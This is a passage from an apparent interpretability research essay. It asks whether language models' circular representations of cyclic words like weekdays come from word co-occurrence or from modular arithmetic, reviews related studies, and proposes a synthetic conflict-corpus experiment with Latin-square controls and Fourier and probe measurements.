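*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) might appear to provide the same kind of test for language models. Hu, Niu and Varma gave trained models sentences about the numbers from 1 to 9, such as "The number after two is three". The sentences covered quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, and properties such as being odd or prime. They then compared the models' vectors for the same numbers across these tasks.

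The arrangement of the numbers stayed almost the same from task to task. After shifting, rotating and rescaling one task's vectors to fit another's, Hu and colleagues found an average mismatch of about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. But the arrangement occupied different directions in different tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematical text, the main directions for one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another.

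This study changes the task while keeping the number words fixed, but only in the prompt. The models were already trained, so the results show how context changes an existing representation, not what created it. The sentences also differ in words other than the number words, which could account for some of the change in direction.

Park similarly found that once a model had learned several tasks, the task name at the start of the prompt barely affected the cities' vectors. So the large differences between his single-task models come from training, and a prompt experiment would not have revealed them.

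### Which statistics have to stay fixed?

In next-token training, researchers can't change the answers without changing the text, because the answers are part of the text. If two corpora matched in every statistic, including combinations as long as a whole line, they would contain the same lines equally often, and a model would have the same thing to learn from both. A comparison that changes the task can therefore hold the statistics fixed only up to some order, unless researchers also change which tokens count towards the loss.

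For date sums, that order should be the second, because the arithmetic rule is a third-order statistic. With a starting day a, an offset b and an answer c, the two corpora need identical tables for all three pairs,

P(a, b), P(a, c) and P(b, c)

but different tables for the three words together, P(a, b, c). Matching the pairs of days alone isn't enough, as the cities and their answers show. The same condition applies to any surrounding text.

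If the geometry still differs reliably across seeds, pair counts can't explain the difference. Park's tasks don't meet this condition, since even the individual characters in their answers have different frequencies. The week is a better subject because it has no edges, so the balanced corpus described earlier has flat pair counts even though all its sums are true.

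## How can a synthetic corpus set the two symmetries against each other?

A balanced corpus of sums can show whether arithmetic produces a ring when the pair counts are flat, but not whether co-occurrence or arithmetic has more influence when a model learns from both, as it does in ordinary text. Comparing their influence requires a corpus in which the co-occurrence of the words favours one ring and the arithmetic favours another. Several published experiments build rings into synthetic data, but in all of them the statistics that could produce the ring also determine the right answers.

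### Rings built into the data

In an early example, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. The networks learned to predict the features of an item, such as that a canary can fly. In one dataset, the researchers arranged the items in a ring and drew the features at random, so that nearby items were more likely to share them. The covariance between items is then circulant, and the network learns Fourier modes. Clusters, trees and grids produced other patterns, so the representation followed the layout the researchers chose.

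The theory also predicts that a deep linear network learns the strongest patterns first, so the ring should appear before its overtones. A network without a hidden layer learns all the patterns at nearly the same time.

The network's only task is to name the items' features, and those features arrange the items in a ring. Neighbouring items share features and therefore have similar correct answers, so whenever the data is cyclic, the task is too.

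The same problem affects a more recent experiment with transformers. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models to memorise graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). The model reads the name of one point and has to predict a point linked to it. On a ring of seven points, it would learn that A leads to B or G, that B leads to A or C, and so on.

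The models' vectors for the points came to reflect distances across the whole graph, including between points that never appeared together. This happened even when the training data contained only links, so it didn't require a multi-step task. The models could instead have stored the links as a lookup table, giving each point an unrelated vector and recording the links in a later layer.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not explain this by any of the usual pressures. The geometry also formed in wide models trained without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). The same architectures could also fit the links with a lookup table, using one trainable layer and frozen vectors. On a small graph, a wide model learned the lookup table in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. For sparse graphs such as rings, the lookup table is at most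 about twice as complex as the geometry.

These results qualify the earlier evidence from autoencoders, which lost the ring of months when they had enough dimensions. Compression can favour a ring, but a model that predicts neighbours may form one without compression. A two-layer version with 100-dimensional vectors had far more dimensions than the graph needed, but used only two for a ring.

However, models with several layers, or with separate vectors for input and output words, sometimes place linked points far apart on the ring, so that the links zigzag across it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace this zigzag to negative eigenvalues in the table of links. For a ring of seven points, the eigenvalues at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 1.25, −0.45 and −1.80, so frequency 3 is the strongest by absolute size. When they also linked each point to itself, the zigzag usually disappeared. For seven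 points, this adds 1 to each eigenvalue and makes frequency 1 the strongest.

However, the experiment does not separate the two explanations for the circle's origin, because each link is both a co-occurring pair and a correct answer.

The closest precedent for a conflict corpus is *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), which studies how editing one fact affects a model's other knowledge. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues arranged the same 2,048 invented entities in three random cyclic orders and trained a two-layer transformer on facts about them. Each fact contains an entity, a relation such as "two steps clockwise in the first order", and the resulting entity. The model's representations came to mirror these cyclic orders.

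The three orders conflict with one another, but within each order co-occurrence still matches the task. The basic relations cover one to four steps in each direction, giving 24 across the three orders. In facts with a single relation, an entity therefore appears with at most 24 of the 2,047 others. These are all close to it on one of the rings, so the pair counts alone would reveal the orders.

### Weekdays in a new order

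We can also give familiar words a new order in the prompt, without retraining the model. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed the seven days of the week around a ring in shuffled order and filled a long prompt with pairs of neighbours from it. Llama-3.1-8B then had to continue the prompt with neighbours on this ring.

With enough examples, the model followed the new order well. But at layer 21, the old calendar ring still occupied the first two principal components of the weekday vectors, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand", the new ring occupied the first two. So a geometry learned in training can persist alongside a new one while a model follows a different order.

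The new order in the prompt may be one the model already represents. Park and colleagues linked only days that are not neighbours in the calendar. Of the 360 cyclic orders of seven days, 23 meet this condition, and two of those are the calendar circle at frequencies 2 and 3. A model trained on ordinary text may have those two rings as overtones of the calendar circle before it reads the prompt. An experiment should therefore exclude both orders, or compare the third and fourth components with those from an ordinary prompt.

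This experiment doesn't separate the explanations either. The model learned the calendar ring from text in which both causes were present, and the pairs that co-occur in the prompt are again the correct answers.

The new ring may also form without the kind of learning that either explanation describes. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* tests a simpler account on prompts that take a random walk through a grid of 16 words. Some attention heads copy information from the previous word into the current one. Since the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, each word's average activation becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours. Switching off the 32 strongest copying heads disrupted the grid and reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30, while switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

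The post then reproduces the grid without a language model. It gives each word a random vector, adds the average of its neighbours' vectors, and plots the result. The same step would work on a ring. Seven random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly equidistant, so each of the three frequencies has about a third of the variance. After one round of mixing, the strengths are proportional to

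(1 + cos(2πk/7))²

and frequency 1 has 81% of the variance.

A ring in the hidden states can therefore be a by-product of the words that surround each target word in the prompt, and it may not be useful to the model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models struggle to apply such a layout when an instruction comes several tokens after the walk. To learn what training does, we should start with the embeddings, which don't depend on the prompt, and measure the hidden states in sentences that give no clue to the order.

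### A proposed corpus

The design below is a proposal. No one seems to have published a run of the full comparison.

The synthetic corpus uses seven target words, called A to G here, and two ways of numbering them from 0 to 6. Order P determines which words occur together, and order Q determines the arithmetic.

1. Place the target words evenly around a circle in order P, and add 21 helper words, also evenly spaced. Seven further tokens represent the offsets 0 to 6.
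2. To write a passage, draw a hidden phase θ at random from the whole circle. Then draw 20 words independently, giving the word at angle t a probability of (1 + 0.8 cos(θ − t))/28.
3. To write a statement, draw a target word a and an offset b uniformly, and write "a b c", where c is the word for which Q(c) = Q(a) + b mod 7.
4. Mix passages and statements in a chosen ratio, and train a small transformer from random weights to predict the next token. Block attention between separate passages and statements, so that no pairs form across their boundaries.

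The hidden phase acts like the time of year. Averaging over it, words i and j occur together in a passage this many times as often as chance:

1 + 0.32 cos(t(i) − t(j))

This gives 1.20 for neighbours in order P, 0.93 for words two apart and 0.71 for words three apart. A word also repeats within a passage 1.32 times as often as chance, which should discourage the zigzag. The helper words carry the same phase, so they support the ring, as "ski" and "beach" do for the months.

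The cosine has another advantage. For three words, the corresponding ratio is

1 + 0.32 (cos(t(i) − t(j)) + cos(t(j) − t(k)) + cos(t(i) − t(k)))

The product of all three cosines averages to zero over the circle, so three words together show nothing beyond the sum of their pairs. The passages therefore contain a pairwise pattern without a third-order one, and the statements contain a third-order pattern without a pairwise one. (The offsets have to be uniform, or the statements would add pair counts of their own.)

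Drawing a new phase for every word, instead of one for every passage, removes the cyclic co-occurrence. Each word is as common as before, but the words in a passage are now independent.

### Which orders conflict

The two orders don't conflict if Q numbers the words as P does but multiplies every number by a constant. Addition works in both, as in the example of the week, and only the meaning of the offset tokens changes. If Q(w) = 2P(w) mod 7, for instance, the token for offset 1 moves a word four places in order P. Since offset tokens are arbitrary symbols, the task for a model trained from random weights is the same as before, with the offset tokens relabeled.

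There are 7! = 5,040 ways to number seven words. Changing the starting word gives seven numberings with the same cyclic structure, and multiplying each by 1 to 6 modulo 7 gives six versions of it, so 42 numberings share each structure. That leaves 5,040/42 = 120 distinct cyclic structures, and any given P conflicts with the other 119.

Some conflict more than others. Let P be alphabetical, and let Q be the order

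A, B, D, C, F, G, E

In this corpus, "B 2 C" is a correct statement, because C comes two places after B in Q. Addition in order Q works on three circles, one for each frequency, and none of them matches the ring that P favours. The table shows how the variance of several perfect arrangements would appear to a researcher who looked for each ring in turn:

| True arrangement | P, frequency 1 | Q, frequency 1 | Q, frequency 2 | Q, frequency 3 |
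|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring in order P | 100% | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Ring in order Q, frequency 1 | 44% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring in order Q, frequency 2 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ring in order Q, frequency 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Seven equidistant words | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The three Q columns add up to 100% in every row because seven centered vectors have only six independent directions, and the three circles of any order use all six. A model therefore has "Fourier power in order Q" whatever it has learned, and only how this power divides among the frequencies is informative. If Q were the order A, B, E, F, C, D, G instead, 65% of the power of a pure P ring would fall on the second Q circle, and a researcher could easily mistake one for the other.

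### A rule without a cycle

The comparison also needs a corpus whose statements have the same pair counts but follow no cyclic rule. Deleting the statements or randomizing the answers would remove the cycle but also make the answers unpredictable.

A better control is a Latin square, a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. The rows are the starting words, the columns are the offsets, and the entries are the answers. Modular addition gives one such table, and we can replace it with another that isn't cyclic.

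If all 49 combinations of start and offset are equally common, every Latin square gives the same uniform pair counts. Each start occurs once with each offset. Each answer appears once per row and once per column, so it also occurs once with each start and once with each offset. Single-word frequencies match under both rules, and so does the lowest loss a model can reach, because the start and offset determine the answer in both cases. The corpora differ only in which three words occur together, so the comparison holds pair statistics exactly fixed.

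A Latin square can fail to be an addition table and still have a cyclic symmetry. For example, we can form the triples

ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB, GAC

in which every two letters share exactly one triple. Pair each offset with a letter, and let the answer be the third member of the triple that contains the start and the offset's letter. (If the two letters are the same, the answer is that letter.) This gives a Latin square that isn't modular addition under any renaming. But if we move every start, offset and answer one letter forward, the table stays the same, so a model could still have a use for a ring.

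Choosing a table at random usually avoids this. There are about 61 trillion Latin squares with seven symbols, and they fall into 564 types if we ignore the names of the rows, columns and symbols. These counts imply that more than four-fifths of the tables have no such symmetry. A computer can check whether the chosen table has any.

Even with the Latin square, the two tasks differ, because a model can compress modular addition into a short rule but can only memorise a random table. If the ring appeared only under addition, the reason might be that addition has a rule, rather than that the rule is cyclic.

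With twelve words, the control can have its own rule, based on the twelve rotations that map a tetrahedron onto itself. These rotations form a group, so performing one and then another always gives one of the twelve. The table of these combinations is a Latin square, so its pair counts are flat too. But repeating any rotation returns every word to its starting place within three steps, so no rotation takes a word around a ring of all twelve. A model could learn this rule without memorising the table, although it may be harder to learn than addition because the order of the two rotations matters.

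A group of twelve that combines a cycle of six with a choice between two is unsuitable, because a model could reasonably represent it with a ring of six pairs. In a conflict corpus with twelve words, Q must also not be P multiplied by 5, 7 or 11, because these multiples leave addition modulo 12 unchanged except for the names of the offsets.

### Measuring both rings

Researchers can apply the Fourier transform that Fu and colleagues used for numbers to the seven words, taken in order P or in order Q. If v(w) is the vector of word w after subtracting the average of the seven, and F(k) is the component at frequency k, the share of the variance on that circle is

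2|F(k)|² / Σ|v(w)|²

The percentages in the table of arrangements are these shares. An experiment should record them for all three frequencies of both orders, in the embeddings and at every layer, from the first training steps to the end. P also needs all three frequencies because of the zigzag.

Park and colleagues used a different score, the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between linked words. It falls when neighbours move closer together, and in their experiments it reached its lowest value shortly before accuracy rose. It isn't enough here because some perfect rings have high energy, as if they were disordered. A ring at frequency 3 would support addition as well as one at frequency 1. For unit vectors, though, the squared distance between neighbours is 0.75 at frequency 1 and 3.80 at frequency 3, compared with 2.33 among seven equidistant words.

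If the model forms both rings, the shares overlap, as the table shows. The researchers could then fit the inner products of the seven vectors as a weighted sum of those expected from each ring, plus an equidistant part. This still describes only seven average vectors, and large Fourier power doesn't guarantee that a probe can read a word's position from individual activations.

Linear readability therefore needs its own test. The researchers would train two probes to predict the cosine and sine of a word's position, one for P and another for Q, then test both in unseen contexts. The probes should use only the first few principal components, because a probe with all the dimensions can read almost any order of seven distinct words. The contexts should include passages, statements and a neutral phrase, because a model might have the P ring in passages and the Q ring in statements, much as Llama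 had two rings of weekdays.

### What each explanation predicts

Crossing the two kinds of passage with the two kinds of statement gives four corpora. The corpus with both patterns has two versions, one where Q equals P and one where they conflict, so the table gives predictions for five corpora. "Q ring" means a ring at any of Q's three frequencies.

| Passages | Statements | If only co-occurrence matters | If only the task matters | If both matter |
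|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent words | Random Latin square | No ring | No ring | No ring |
| Cyclic in P | Random Latin square | P ring | No ring | P ring |
| Independent words | Addition in Q | No ring | Q ring | Q ring |
| Cyclic in P | Addition in P | P ring, no stronger than with the Latin square | Ring at any frequency of P | P ring, stronger than with the Latin square |
| Cyclic in P | Addition in Q | P ring | Q ring | Both rings, or a compromise |

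The two extreme explanations have already failed in simpler settings, where word embeddings form rings without a task and small networks form them from sums in which all pairs are equally common. The corpora with a single cyclic pattern therefore serve mainly to check that this model and training method can produce each ring. If addition alone gives no Q ring, for example, we could not attribute its absence in the conflict corpus to co-occurrence.

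That could easily happen with seven words, because there are only 49 statements and a model may memorise them. If it does, the researchers should use 59 words, because Zhong and colleagues obtained circles from addition with that number. For any prime number n of words, there are (n − 2)! cyclic structures, so conflicting orders are plentiful. With 59 words, the researchers could also leave some out when fitting the probes and check whether the probes place them correctly.

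Testing whether the model has learned the rule requires withholding some of the sums from training. This makes the pair counts slightly uneven, so this test should use a separate run from the exact comparison.

The conflict corpus is the main test. If the model answers the sums correctly, forms a clear P ring and shows no more of Q than the table of arrangements predicts for a pure P ring, then co-occurrence determined the geometry despite the cyclic task. If instead the P ring is weaker than in the corpus with the random Latin square, the addition rule must have weakened it, because the two corpora have the same passages and pair counts.

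The outcome will probably depend on the ratio of statements to passages, so a single run isn't enough. The researchers could keep the passages fixed and increase the number of statements from none to ten times the number of passages, with a matching Latin-square corpus at each step. The matching corpora are necessary because adding statements also makes the target words more common. In the autoencoders in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the months lost their ring at a width where Roman numerals were still in order, so the compression a ring needs can differ between groups of words.

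The low end of this range is the most relevant to natural text, where date arithmetic is probably rare. If the Q ring appeared only when sums made up half of the corpus, it would be hard to argue that the task explains the circular feature for months of the year.

The order in which the rings form during training provides another test. Adler and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis from 2026 in which averages over the corpus drive the early stages of transformer training. If that holds here, the P ring should form first in the conflict corpus, and any Q ring should appear later. The P ring may not form immediately either, since the models in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' lookup-table experiments learned individual links well before they formed a geometry.

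If arithmetic builds on a ring that co-occurrence has already produced, the model should learn the sums in fewer steps when Q equals P than when they conflict. It should also tend to use frequency 1, even though the sums alone favour no frequency. With passages of independent words, the choice of Q should make no difference, which researchers should check. Equal learning speeds in the two cyclic corpora would suggest that the existing ring doesn't help the model learn arithmetic.

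### Controls

Each run should use a new random seed and a new pair of orders, chosen to overlap as evenly as possible. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small initial weights developed almost the same similarities between items, while those with large initial weights did not. The initial weights should therefore be small, and their scale should be the same for every corpus. Park's single-task models of the same cities varied between seeds, so each corpus needs several runs even with small initial weights.

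Independent passages have no pairwise pattern, so a further control should give the words a pattern that isn't cyclic. For instance, each passage could favour one of three topics (A and B; C and D; or E, F and G), with probabilities that keep every word equally common. If a strong non-cyclic pattern also slowed the learning of addition, the slowdown in the conflict corpus would not be specific to rings.

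Allowing at most one target word in each passage would test the role of the helper words. The P order could then affect the target words only through the helpers, as it affected the months after Karkada and colleagues erased the month pairs. Comparing this corpus with one that has no helpers would show how much of the P ring comes from the helpers and how much from target words appearing together.

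Two training choices could also favour one explanation. The first is weight decay, which encourages compact solutions. The small networks that learned addition seemed to need it, so the experiment should include runs with and without it. The second is which tokens the loss covers. If it covered every token in the passages but only the answers in the statements, the model would not be trained to predict the unpredictable starts and offsets. If that changed the balance between the two rings, the answer would depend on the training objective, even with this controlled corpus.
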